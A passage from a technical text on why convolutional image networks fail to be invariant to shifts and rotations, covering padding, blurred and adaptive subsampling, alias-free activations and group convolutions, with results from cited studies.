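Small objects are harder to detect consistently across positions. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) investigated a detector that found a clearly visible traffic light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after the car had moved slightly forward. They fed the detector an all-zero image and averaged the feature maps of each layer. The second layer's map was constant except for a one-pixel rim. In later layers, the rim thickened into lines that moved inward and lowered the traffic-light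 score in a band near the top of the image. A traffic light inside the band scored 7%, far below the detection threshold. When the team moved the scene up or down, the score was high again.

The rim differed from side to side, which the team attributes to uneven padding. Adding one zero on each side of an image 224 pixels wide makes it 226 wide. A filter of width 3 that moves in steps of 2 produces 112 outputs and covers 2 × 111 + 3 = 225 positions, so it uses the zero on the left but does not reach the one on the right. Similarly, it uses the zeros at the top but not those at the bottom. This happens again at each later layer with a stride of 2, so the filters learn from data with zeros on only two sides.

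An image 225 pixels wide avoids the problem, because 225 + 2 = 227 = 2 × 112 + 3. For networks with five such layers, the width and height must be one more than a multiple of 32. Retraining at 225 × 225 raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01% for ResNet-50 and from 68.19% to 68.80% for MobileNet. The two networks also retrained at 226 × 226 improved no further, so the gain doesn't come from a larger input.

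The team replaced the detector's zero padding with a mirror image of the border and retrained it. A predicted box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. By that standard, average precision, which combines missed lights and false alarms in one score, rose from 49.6% to 57.0%. The blind band disappeared, but the right and bottom borders remained difficult, which the team attributes to the uneven image size.

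A single extra row of pixels can affect other symmetries too. *When Does an E(2)-Steerable CNN Guarantee Invariant Galaxy Classification?* (2026) describes a network whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns and reflections. On images of 150 × 150 pixels, the error was no larger than rounding error. With the same weights, padding the images to 151 × 151 raised the error to about 25% at the first pooling layer. Changing the stride to 1 removed this error.

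### The final layer

A fully connected final layer can reveal position without any help from padding. It flattens the feature map y and gives each position n its own weight v[n]:

score = Σₙ v[n] y[n]

If the feature map moves by t places, the score becomes

Σₙ v[n] y[n − t] = Σₙ v[n + t] y[n]

The scores before and after a shift are equal for every feature map and every shift only if all the weights are equal, in which case the layer computes a multiple of the mean response. Suppose the responses 7 and 3 are at positions 3 and 4, and the weights at positions 3, 4 and 5 are 1, 0 and 2. The score is 7, but shifting the responses one place to the right changes it to 6. The flattened and averaged versions of VGG-16 in the first section differed in this dependence on position.

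Rotating an image also moves features to new positions. In the galaxy study, a network with equivariant layers that flattened its features at the end was 90.9% accurate, but it changed its answer for 82 of 833 galaxies when the images were rotated or reflected. Global average pooling removed every such change but lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points after 300 training steps. A version that kept some information about distance from the centre lost only about 3 points. Longer training narrowed the gap, so the loss from averaging is smaller than the early figures suggest.

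Global average pooling does not remove position information that earlier layers have encoded in the features. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which cell of a black grid contained a small photograph. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and global average pooling of these channels produced the answer directly. The network was 100% accurate on grids of up to 7 × 7 cells. A channel that responds only to objects at the top left has a high mean only when an object is there, so the pattern of means across channels still encodes position.

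The network also reached 100% with *reflection padding*, which mirrors the values next to the border, and with *replication padding*, which repeats the outermost value. This may be because both place copies of nearby features beyond the border, and the distance between a feature and its copy depends on the feature's position.

### Comparing the types of padding

Kayhan and van Gemert tested how readily a network uses position when it should not. The task was to decide whether a red square was left or right of a green one on a black background. In training, one class always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another swapped it.

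The table combines their results with the 2021 read-out experiment and the one-dimensional example. In that example, the response to the pattern in the middle sums to 10 for every type of padding.

| Padding | Response at the right end | Border visible in a uniform image | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped | Position read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | 100.0% | 0.2% | 0.20 |
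| Zeros | 7 | Yes | 99.8% | 8.4% | 0.41 |
| Full, with zeros | 10 | Yes | 89.7% | 89.7% | – |
| Circular | 10 | No | 73.7% | 73.7% | 0.30 |
| Reflection | 6 | No | – | – | 0.21 |
| Replication | 4 | No | – | – | 0.22 |

Networks without padding rely on position more than any others in the colour task but reveal the least about position in the read-out, because the two experiments measure different things. The colour task, on a black background, is sensitive to lost responses, and a network without padding loses the most. The read-out depends on a visible marker at the border, which zero padding provides.

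Full padding recovers the lost responses, but in a bright image the zeros still mark the border. In the 2020 experiment, increasing the padding of the small read-out layer from one zero to two raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.40. On photographs, full padding helped only modestly. When Kayhan and van Gemert trained on a fifth of ImageNet's classes, it raised consistency from 86.4% to 88.4% for ResNet-18 and from 90.2% to 91.4% for ResNet-50. With 50 training images for each of the 1,000 classes, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but the advantage disappeared with plenty of data. Full padding also enlarges the feature maps at every layer, and training ResNet-50 took 15% longer.

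*Circular padding* is the only type in the table that loses no responses and adds no visible border to a uniform image. It turns the line back into a ring, so the proof in the first section holds exactly, but only for circular shifts. A moving camera also brings new scenery into the frame, which a circular shift does not. Circular padding puts unrelated parts of a photograph side by side, such as a wall and a window, and the resulting seam may explain its read-out score of 0.30. Circular padding suits panoramas that cover a full circle.

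In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, four networks with a redesigned subsampling step had 100% consistency on CIFAR-10 with circular padding and circular shifts. With zero padding and shifted crops, the redesign no longer guaranteed full consistency but still improved it. The redesigned networks had between 92.5% and 95.2% consistency, compared with 88.9% to 91.4% for ordinary networks.

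Reflection padding hides the border in smooth regions and adds no content from distant parts of the image. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues recommend it as the default. It is not exact, as the response of 6 in the table shows, and it can be slower than zero padding. Alsallakh and colleagues report that networks can train and run up to 50% faster with zero padding than with the alternatives.

Another option is to surround the image with a margin wide enough to keep the border from affecting the object. The margin has to exceed the reach of the filters, which is large in deep networks. Adding 64 pixels on each side of a 224 × 224 image multiplies the number of pixels by 2.5, and adding 128 multiplies it by 4.6. A ResNet-18 trained to detect position could still do so 128 pixels from the border.

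If the output is an image, one can instead discard its border. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) describes a network that sharpens large images tile by tile. Cropping five pixels from each side of the output removed the visible seams between tiles and evened out the differences between padding methods. However, neighbouring tiles must then overlap, and the crop discards 19% of the area of an output tile 100 pixels wide. A classifier that averages its last feature map has no such simple remedy, because after many layers the disturbance may cover the whole map.

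Recent work on physical simulations shows that the right padding depends on what lies beyond the border. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) started with an exactly equivariant network and removed its special features one at a time. On gratings, which are repeating structures, zero padding did the most damage because it gives the structure an end that it doesn't physically have. In *Physics-based machine learning for mantle convection simulations* (2025), the border is a real boundary of the simulated region. Zero and replication padding caused errors there that grew into false bubbles of hot material and destabilised the simulation, so the researchers switched to separate learned filters for the interior, edges and corners. These filters improve accuracy by making the network treat positions differently, so they don't help someone who wants invariance.

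### When position is useful

In many tasks, an object's position is evidence about what it is. Sky is usually at the top of a photograph, and images from a fixed security camera or a retinal scan always have the same framing. Kayhan and van Gemert agree that a network should use position when position truly separates the classes. With little data, however, the network may learn an accidental link between position and class.

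Labelling every pixel of a street scene is one task that benefits from position information. In a 2021 study, Islam and colleagues trained the same network on the Cityscapes street photographs with three types of padding and measured how much the predicted regions overlapped the true ones.

| Padding | Whole image | Outermost 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 74.0% | 72.6% |
| Reflection | 73.9% | 71.9% |
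| None | 69.1% | 63.7% |

The large gap between zero padding and no padding is a poor measure of the value of position, because a network without padding also processes the border less thoroughly. Reflection padding is a fairer comparison, and zero padding beats it by only 0.1 points overall and 0.7 near the edge. Reflection padding did better at recognising textures, where position should not matter. On a dataset of ground surfaces, ResNet-50 reached 85.0% with reflection padding and 81.7% with zero padding.

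Image generators can also use the border. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) models networks that build an image from local patches. Without a border, a patch from anywhere in the training images could appear anywhere in the generated image, but zero padding limits patches at the corners and edges to drawing on training patches from matching corners and edges.

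## Redesigning layers so that shifts do not change the output

Strides and nonlinear layers cause most of the failures away from the image edges, so the remedies replace one or both. Removing the strides or choosing the subsampling grid to suit each image makes a network exactly invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts. Alias-free layers extend this to fractional shifts. Blurring before each stride does not guarantee invariance, but it adds little computation and usually raises accuracy.

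### Removing the strides

If every layer has a stride of 1, the two-line proof in the first section applies to the whole network. The result is exact for whole-pixel shifts as long as the image edges have no effect, either because the padding and the shifts are both circular or because the object stays far from the border on a plain background.

Setting a stride to 1 also shrinks the area of the original image that later filters cover. *Dilation* restores this area by spacing out the weights of those filters. If the original stride was 2, the weights of each later filter fall on every second position. Azulay and Weiss show that subsampling the dilated network's output gives exactly the strided network's output. The dilated network therefore computes the strided network's result for every possible sampling grid.

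Removing the strides from a network greatly increases the computation and memory it needs. A layer that used to follow k strides of 2 now has 4ᵏ times as many positions to process. For example, five such strides reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 feature map. Without them, the last map is 224 × 224, with 1,024 times as many values to compute and store.

Azulay and Weiss tried the method on the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, using two small networks modelled on AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network. Both were about 80% accurate. The one without subsampling was fully invariant, even for shrunken pictures on a black background, which it had never seen in training. Azulay and Weiss don't consider the method feasible for large images. An accuracy of 80% is also low for CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stronger network would do equally well without subsampling.

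### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang keeps the strides and puts a fixed blur directly before each one. The step that blurs and then subsamples is called *BlurPool*.

| Ordinary layer | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Max-pooling with stride 2 | Max-pooling with stride 1, then BlurPool |
| Convolution with stride 2, then ReLU | Convolution with stride 1, ReLU, then BlurPool |
| Average pooling with stride 2 | BlurPool |

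The blur weights are (1, 1), (1, 2, 1) or (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), divided by their sum and applied both horizontally and vertically. Earlier networks treated blurring and max-pooling as alternatives. Zhang's design combines them by taking the maximum at a stride of 1, which preserves shift-equivariance, and then blurring the result before subsampling it.

In the earlier max-pooling example, a stride of 1 gave 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring that output with (1, 2, 1)/4 and keeping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1. If the signal moves by one pixel, the result is 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The values still differ, but both sets add up to 3, whereas the sums without the blur were 2 and 4.

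On ImageNet, the widest of the three blurs raised the consistency of ResNet-50 from 89.2% to 91.3%. Doubling the number of layers, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised it by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although it removes information. Zhang had not expected this and attributes it to regularisation, meaning that the blur makes the network less likely to fit accidental detail. The blurred network's average error on images corrupted by noise, fog and other effects also fell, from 60.6% to 58.1%.

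BlurPool adds no trainable weights. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, a seven-value blur made each prediction about 12% slower. The slowdown is greater where a convolution had a stride, because the convolution now computes four times as many outputs before BlurPool discards most of them. For this reason, Zhang did not blur the first strided convolution, which works at full image resolution, so some aliasing remains in these networks.

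In a network that draws building façades, the widest blur made the output most stable under shifts but visibly removed detail. Letting training adjust the blur weights lowered the VGG network's consistency from 98.4% to 97.3%, since nothing in the training loss rewards stability under shifts.

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own one-pixel shifts. For small pictures inside a larger frame, the shift still changed about 15% of predictions, compared with 18 to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks on black frames. With ordinary crops, predictions were stable for images that resembled the training set, but up to 20% changed for unusual ones. They attributed the remaining errors to ReLU, which turns small differences between the blurred samples into large ones.

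*UNet-AF* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It describes an alias-free version of the U-Net, a network that outputs an image, trained here to sharpen blurred pictures. Putting back any one layer that causes aliasing worsened equivariance by about 40 decibels, making the error about 100 times larger. Max-pooling followed by a blur was no better for equivariance than plain max-pooling. This is compatible with Zhang's results, because consistency measures only whether the predicted class changes, and a blur can prevent many such changes while leaving the features far from exactly equivariant.

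### Choosing the subsampling grid

With a stride of 2, a feature map has four polyphase components. On a ring, a whole-pixel shift of the image changes the order of these components and may shift them, but their values stay the same. An ordinary stride always keeps the component in the first place on the list, whichever that happens to be. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* proposes *adaptive polyphase sampling* (APS), which looks at the contents instead:

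1. Divide the feature map into its s² components, where s is the stride. Each component includes all channels, so that different features at the same place stay together.
2. Compute the norm of each component, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.
3. Keep the component with the largest norm.

The table shows a single spike on a ring of eight positions.

| Spike at position | Even samples (0, 2, 4, 6) | Odd samples (1, 3, 5, 7) | Sum with an ordinary stride | Kept by APS | Sum with APS |
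|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Odd | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Even | 1 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | Odd | 1 |

The ordinary stride loses the spike whenever it is at an odd position. APS always keeps it, and the three signals it passes on are shifted copies of one another. ReLU and all later layers therefore produce shifted copies too, and global average pooling gives the same result for each. This guarantee depends only on the design, so it holds even for a network with random weights. With blurring, the sampled values change as the input shifts.

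Besides circular shifts and circular padding, the guarantee also depends on the stride dividing the height and width of each feature map evenly. For example, with a stride of 2 and an odd number of positions numbered from 0, the first and last positions are both even. Circular padding makes them neighbors, so a one-position shift no longer simply swaps the even and odd components.

The other condition is that no two components tie for the largest norm. In the signal 0, 3, 0, 4, 5, 0, 0, 0, for example, the even samples contain a 5 and the odd samples a 3 and a 4, so both norms are 5. If the program keeps the even samples when there is a tie, the pooled sum is 5. After a one-pixel shift, the 3 and the 4 are at even positions, and the sum becomes 7. Exact ties between different components are rare in photographs. In two ImageNet networks that combined APS with a blur, they affected 2 of the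 50,000 test images in one network and 10 in the other. Adding a second kind of norm to the first would break most of these ties, including the one in the example, where the sums of absolute values are 5 and 7.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 trained without random shifts. The blur is the five-value version. The circular shifts were up to 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and up to 32 on ImageNet. The networks in the crop test used ordinary zero padding.

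| Subsampling | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 consistency, circular | CIFAR-10 consistency, crops | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet consistency, circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 90.9% | 90.8% | 64.9% | 80.4% |
| Blur | 94.3% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 66.9% | 87.9% |
| APS | 94.0% | 100% | 95.1% | 67.1% | 100% |
| APS and blur | 94.5% | 100% | 96.3% | 67.5% | 99.98% |

APS clearly outperforms blurring on circular shifts but only matches it on shifted crops. Combining the two works better than using either alone, because APS makes the choice of samples consistent and blurring reduces the aliasing within them.

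APS's guarantee also holds for images unlike the training set. On upside-down CIFAR-10 test images, the blurred network's consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2%, while the APS network's stayed at 100%. Accuracy fell below 48% for both networks, so the APS network's predictions were consistent but mostly wrong.

Later methods use other rules to choose the grid. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* describes *learnable polyphase sampling*, which replaces the norm with a small trained network that scores each component. This network has no strides and ends in global pooling, so its scores don't depend on position. If the output is an image, the main network must also store the choice of grid and put the samples back in the same places when it enlarges the feature map.

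Two papers apply the idea to vision transformers, whose patches usually lie on a fixed grid. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) shifts the input so that the component with the largest norm falls on the positions the next layer uses, and that layer can then stay unchanged. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) instead redesigns the parts that depend on the grid, including the steps that divide the image into patches and merge neighbouring ones.

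*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) introduces a layer that shrinks the feature map without selecting samples. The layer finds the largest value in the map, represents the map as a sum of smooth wave-like patterns centred on that point, and builds a smaller map from the coarser patterns. The centre moves with the image, so the representation stays the same. The layer has no trainable weights, and consistency was 100% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of rotated digits. The paper refers to arbitrary shifts, but its proof covers only circular whole-pixel shifts and requires the largest value to be unique.

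These guarantees don't cover fractional shifts, because none of the new components then matches an old one. Michaeli and colleagues searched for the worst shift of at most one pixel, in steps as small as a twelfth of a pixel. The accuracy of an APS version of ConvNeXt fell from 82.1% to 76.3%, slightly below the ordinary network's 77.8% under the same test.

### Alias-free activations

An alias-free network has to control the new frequencies that its nonlinear layers create. Karras and colleagues did this approximately for image generators by applying each nonlinearity on a finer grid. Michaeli and colleagues made the method exact by also replacing the nonlinearity with a polynomial. For a polynomial of degree d, the layer works as follows:

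1. Upsample the feature map by a factor of (d + 1)/2, using the interpolation formula from the sampling theorem.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the Nyquist frequency of the original grid.
4. Downsample to the original size.

The factor follows from a short calculation. The original grid holds frequencies of up to ½ cycle per pixel, and the polynomial raises this to at most d/2. On a grid with r samples per pixel, a frequency f that is too high for the grid reappears as r − f. The lowest frequency at which anything can reappear is therefore r − d/2. As long as this is at least ½, step 3 removes all the aliased waves and leaves the rest untouched:

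r − d/2 ≥ ½, so r ≥ (d + 1)/2

For a polynomial of degree 2, upsampling by a factor of r = 1.5 is enough. Some frequencies still alias on the finer grid, but only into the range that the filter removes. ReLU, however, creates frequencies with no upper limit, so at every value of r some of them alias to below ½, where no filter can separate them from the true signal.

Upsampling fixes the earlier example in which cubing failed. On the original grid, the cubes added up to 0.75 before the shift and −0.75 after it. For cubing, the formula gives an upsampling factor of 2, which produces the six samples 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 before the shift and 0.5, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 after it. The cubes now add up to 0 in both cases.

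### An alias-free ConvNeXt

Michaeli and colleagues rebuilt ConvNeXt this way, using circular padding, filtering out high frequencies before every stride, and dividing each layer's features by one standard deviation shared by all positions. Each channel's activation function is its own polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with learned coefficients. The polynomials start out close to GELU, the smooth relative of ReLU that ConvNeXt normally uses.

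The table shows ImageNet results as they added the changes one after another. Consistency is for circular shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Whole-pixel consistency | Half-pixel consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt with circular padding | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| + polynomial activation | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| + filter before each stride | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| + extra activation before the first stride | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
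| + alias-free normalisation | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| + upsampling around each activation | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |
| APS instead of these changes | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% |

Without the last change, consistency stays at about 97%, so filtering before the strides is not enough, even with an ideal filter. The extra activation is needed because ConvNeXt has no nonlinearity before its first stride. A filter there on its own lowers the resolution of the photograph, which reduced accuracy by almost 3 points. With an activation before the filter, the network can turn fine detail into coarser features that the filter does not remove.

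The finished network is 1.1 points less accurate than the original, which Michaeli and colleagues attribute mainly to the new normalisation, but its accuracy doesn't depend on the shift. The next table shows accuracy when an attacker picks the worst circular shift for each image.

| Network | No shift | Whole pixels, up to 31 | Half pixels, up to 31.5 | Fractions, up to 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
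| Ordinary | 82.1% | 76.6% | 73.7% | 77.8% |
| APS | 82.1% | 82.1% | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| Alias-free | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The guarantee covers only circular shifts computed with the interpolation formula. On other shifts, the network was imperfect but still did better than the other networks. With crops moved by up to 10 pixels, its worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points above the ordinary network's and 2 points above APS's. With bilinear interpolation and a black margin wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, its lead was more than 4 points.

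Michaeli and colleagues name some applications in which a real movement is close to a circular shift. An object in front of a uniform background, such as a retina in a medical scan, looks the same after a real movement as after a circular shift. The same is true of the view from a panoramic camera that turns horizontally.

The main drawback is speed. On eight graphics processors, the alias-free network trained for 418 hours, compared with 84 for the ordinary one and 93 for APS. A single prediction took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. Most of the extra time goes into upsampling and downsampling around every activation. Karras and colleagues made a similar network of their own train about ten times faster by combining these steps in one specialised program, so doing the same here could probably close part of the gap.

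Polynomials can also make training unstable because they grow faster than ReLU for large inputs. Michaeli and colleagues had to search for a suitable activation scale before accuracy recovered.

### An alias-free vision transformer

Michaeli and Soudry carried the method over to transformers in 2025. Besides its activations and normalisation, a transformer has an attention step that mixes information from different patches. For N patches with D features each, attention computes three N × D tables called queries Q, keys K and values V, all of them linear functions of the features. Standard attention then compares every patch with every other:

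output = softmax(QKᵀ/√D) V

The softmax turns each row of the N × N comparison into positive weights that add up to 1. It is a nonlinear operation on signals that vary with position, so it creates aliasing as ReLU does. XCiT, the transformer that Michaeli and Soudry started from, compares features instead of patches:

output = V softmax(KᵀQ/τ)

Here τ is a learned constant, and XCiT first scales each column of K and Q to the same length. Each entry of KᵀQ is a sum over all positions, Σₙ K[n, i] Q[n, j]. A shift moves both columns by the same amount and leaves the sum unchanged. Fractional shifts also leave it unchanged, because they multiply the Fourier transforms of both columns by the same phase factor, which cancels in the product. The softmax therefore produces weights that don't depend on the shift. The output mixes the columns of V using these weights, so it moves with the image.

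Cutting an image into 16 × 16 patches amounts to a stride of 16, and an alias-free filter for such a stride would erase most of the detail. XCiT reaches the same patch size through several convolutions with small strides, so each step can use a milder filter and an activation. Michaeli and Soudry also dropped the *positional encoding*, a signal that gives a transformer the position of each patch. Removing it from the ordinary XCiT-Nano raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 70.7%.

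They followed the exact method except that they kept GELU and applied it on an upsampled grid, because using polynomial activations throughout lowered XCiT-Nano's accuracy to 65.8%. The table gives the ImageNet results for circular shifts. Its worst-case columns use the two grids of 169 shifts described in the section on measurement.

| Network | Accuracy | Whole-pixel consistency | Half-pixel consistency | Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | Worst-case accuracy, half pixels |
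|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, ordinary | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Nano, APS | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 69.9% | 69.5% |
| Small, ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Small, APS | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The alias-free networks fall short of a perfect score on whole-pixel shifts but gain far more on half-pixel shifts than they lose, with almost no drop in accuracy. APS did not reduce accuracy in ResNet-18 or ConvNeXt, but it lowered accuracy by 2 points in XCiT-Nano.

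Other work supports the choice of GELU. A proof of equivariance requires a polynomial activation, but a smooth activation such as GELU comes very close to equivariance with enough upsampling. *Low-Rank Clebsch–Gordan Coupling for Equivariant Spherical Forecasting* (2026) measured the error in a single untrained layer block for data on a sphere, where rotations take the place of shifts. GELU had a relative error of about 0.1 on the original grid, 0.00025 with upsampling by 2, and 0.000006 with upsampling by 3. A polynomial of degree 2 had an error of 0.000001. In *UNet-AF*, polynomials were less equivariant in practice than filtered ordinary activations, probably because squaring magnifies rounding errors from earlier layers.

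The effect on accuracy depends on how much training data there is. When Michaeli and Soudry fine-tuned the ImageNet networks on smaller data sets, the alias-free XCiT-Small was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, scoring 85.8% against 85.6% on CIFAR-100 and 93.0% against 92.6% on Stanford Cars. When they trained both networks from scratch on the same data sets, the alias-free one was less accurate, scoring 83.4% against 85.3% on CIFAR-100 and 88.5% against 89.6% on Stanford Cars. One might expect the opposite, since a built-in symmetry should help most when examples are scarce. They used the ordinary XCiT's training settings, which may have put the alias-free network at a disadvantage.

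In the more realistic tests with shifted crops and bilinear shifts, the alias-free XCiT-Small had higher worst-case accuracy than the ordinary and APS versions. It also beat the three other transformers tested: CvT-13 and Swin-T, which are about the same size, and ViT-Base, which is about three times as large.

The alias-free form again needs more computing time. XCiT-Small took 69 hours to train in its ordinary form, 98 with APS and 487 in the alias-free form, about seven times as long as the ordinary one. Michaeli and Soudry attribute the slowdown to the Fourier transforms used for resampling, which run inefficiently on current graphics processors. The redesign adds no weights, but it needs more memory, so they had to halve the number of images the network processes at once.

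### Changing only the final layers

In April 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tried an approach that takes much less compute. They kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16, including all the strides, and replaced only the part that turns feature maps into class scores. Besides the flattened and averaged versions described in the first section, they tested two that use averages from every pooling layer. To shift an image, they tiled copies of it side by side, moved the tiling by up to 50 pixels and cut out one piece of the original size, which is equivalent to a circular shift.

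| Input to the classifier | Trainable weights | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened final map | 5,243,040 | 64% | 9 points |
| Average of the final map | 82,080 | 66.4% | 6 points |
| Averages after every pooling layer | 235,680 | 63.6% | 5 points |
| Flattened final map and all the averages | 5,478,560 | 67% | 9 points |

The last row shows that adding averages does not help while the flattened map remains, because the classifier can still rely on position. The version with the smallest loss is also less accurate on unshifted images. Adding its loss back to its mean accuracy gives about 69%, compared with 73% for the flattened map and 72% for the average of the final map. The average of the final map, the simplest version, is therefore the best compromise, with 98% fewer trainable weights than the flattened map and almost the same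 accuracy on unshifted images.

Someone with an old network and little computing power can make this change without retraining the convolutional layers. It does not help ResNet-50 and other networks that already average their final feature maps.

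## Building in rotations and reflections

The redesigned layers in the previous section handle shifts but not rotations. A 3 × 3 filter with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right detects vertical edges. On a 4 × 4 image whose left half is 0 and right half is 1, its response is 3 at all four positions where it fits. Rotating the image by a quarter turn makes the left and right columns of every window the same, so all four responses become 0. An ordinary network can learn a second filter for horizontal edges, but its design doesn't require it to.

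### What a turned image does to a filter

Let f(y) be the image's value at pixel y and ψ the filter. With a stride of 1, the response at position x is

[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − x)

Let r be a quarter turn about the centre. The turned image has the value f(r⁻¹y) at pixel y, so its response at x is

Σ_y f(r⁻¹y) ψ(y − x) = Σ_z f(z) ψ(rz − x), substituting y = rz

= Σ_z f(z) ψ(r(z − r⁻¹x))

The weights ψ(ru) are those of the filter turned the opposite way. This proves Cohen and Welling's rule from the first section, that convolving a turned image with a filter gives the same result as convolving the original image with the filter turned the opposite way and then turning the output.

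A single filter is therefore equivariant to quarter turns if it looks the same after a quarter turn. No other filter is, because an image with one bright pixel reproduces the filter's weights in the output. In a 3 × 3 filter, the four corner weights must be equal and the four side weights must be equal, which leaves three free weights out of nine. Such a filter responds equally to vertical and horizontal edges. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, tested a network with only fully symmetric filters on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Its error was 5.2%, compared with 2.9% for an ordinary network.

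### Group convolution

A *group convolution* uses asymmetric filters and applies each one in every orientation of a chosen group. A network built for the group of four quarter turns has three parts.

The *lifting layer* applies each filter to the image in four orientations, producing four feature maps per filter. In the edge example, the responses at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees are 3, 0, −3 and 0, which become 3, 0, 0 and 0 after ReLU. Turning the image by 90 degrees changes these to 0, 3, 0 and 0. In general, each map turns with the image and moves to the next place in the set of four.

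The *group layers* that follow have to account for this movement. Each of their filters has a separate set of weights for each incoming orientation. The program turns a filter by turning each set of weights and moving it to the next orientation. This lets the filter detect features in a fixed arrangement, such as two edges meeting in a corner, whichever way the corner points.

The four orientations form a ring, and a quarter turn shifts them one position around it. The table shows what a group layer computes at the centre pixel, which a turn leaves in place, when the filter covers only that pixel. The weights are 1 for a feature in the filter's own orientation, 2 for one a quarter turn further on, and 0 for the other two.

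| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, lifted | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| After the group layer | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Turned image, lifted | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| After the group layer | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

At the end of the network, *pooling over orientation* takes the maximum or mean across each set of four maps. Global average pooling then removes position, so the result is invariant to quarter turns and shifts.

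The proof for the group layers has the same form as the proof for shifts. Let g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation, and let u be any member of the group. The layer computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹h)

After the transformation u, the input is f(u⁻¹h), and the output becomes

Σ_h f(u⁻¹h) ψ(g⁻¹h) = Σ_h f(h) ψ(g⁻¹uh), substituting uh for h

= Σ_h f(h) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹h) = [f ⋆ ψ](u⁻¹g)

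This is the original output, transformed by u. The substitution works because as h ranges over the whole group, so does uh. Pointwise nonlinearities preserve this result, but the four maps from one filter must share one bias and one normalisation scale and offset.

Pooling over orientation too early discards the relative orientation of features, so later layers can't use it. Cohen and Welling got an error of 3.21% on rotated digits when they pooled after every layer and 2.28% when they pooled only at the end.

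### Weights, memory and computation

A group layer needs four times as many weights per filter as an ordinary layer with the same number of filters, because each filter has a set of weights for each incoming orientation. Cohen and Welling halved the number of filters in every layer to keep the number of weights constant. The table shows the calculation for a 3 × 3 layer in the middle of a network, where the previous layer has the same number of filters.

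| Layer | Filters | Feature maps | Weights | Multiplications per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 64 | 36,864 | 36,864 |
| Group, same number of filters | 64 | 256 | 147,456 | 589,824 |
| Group, same number of weights | 32 | 128 | 36,864 | 147,456 |
| Group, same number of feature maps | 16 | 64 | 9,216 | 36,864 |

With the same number of weights as an ordinary convolutional layer, the group layer stores twice as many feature values and does four times the computation. With all eight rotations and reflections of the square, these factors rise to about 2.8 and 8. Turning the filters takes almost no computation, since the program only rearranges their weights. It can then pass the enlarged set of filters to a standard convolution routine.

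In *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016) rotate the feature maps instead of the filters, which gives the same responses up to a rotation. This is easier to add to existing software as a separate layer, but it requires square feature maps and four copies of each. Rotating the filters uses less memory because filters are usually much smaller than feature maps.

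### Finer angles

Only the eight symmetries of the square map the pixel grid onto itself. For a 45-degree turn, a 3 × 3 filter would need weights between the pixels. *Steerable filters* avoid interpolating the weights by building each filter from fixed patterns, which consist of a ring around the centre multiplied by a wave that runs around the ring. If φ is the angle around the ring, turning a wave by θ only mixes two patterns in new proportions:

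cos(m(φ − θ)) = cos(mθ) cos(mφ) + sin(mθ) sin(mφ)

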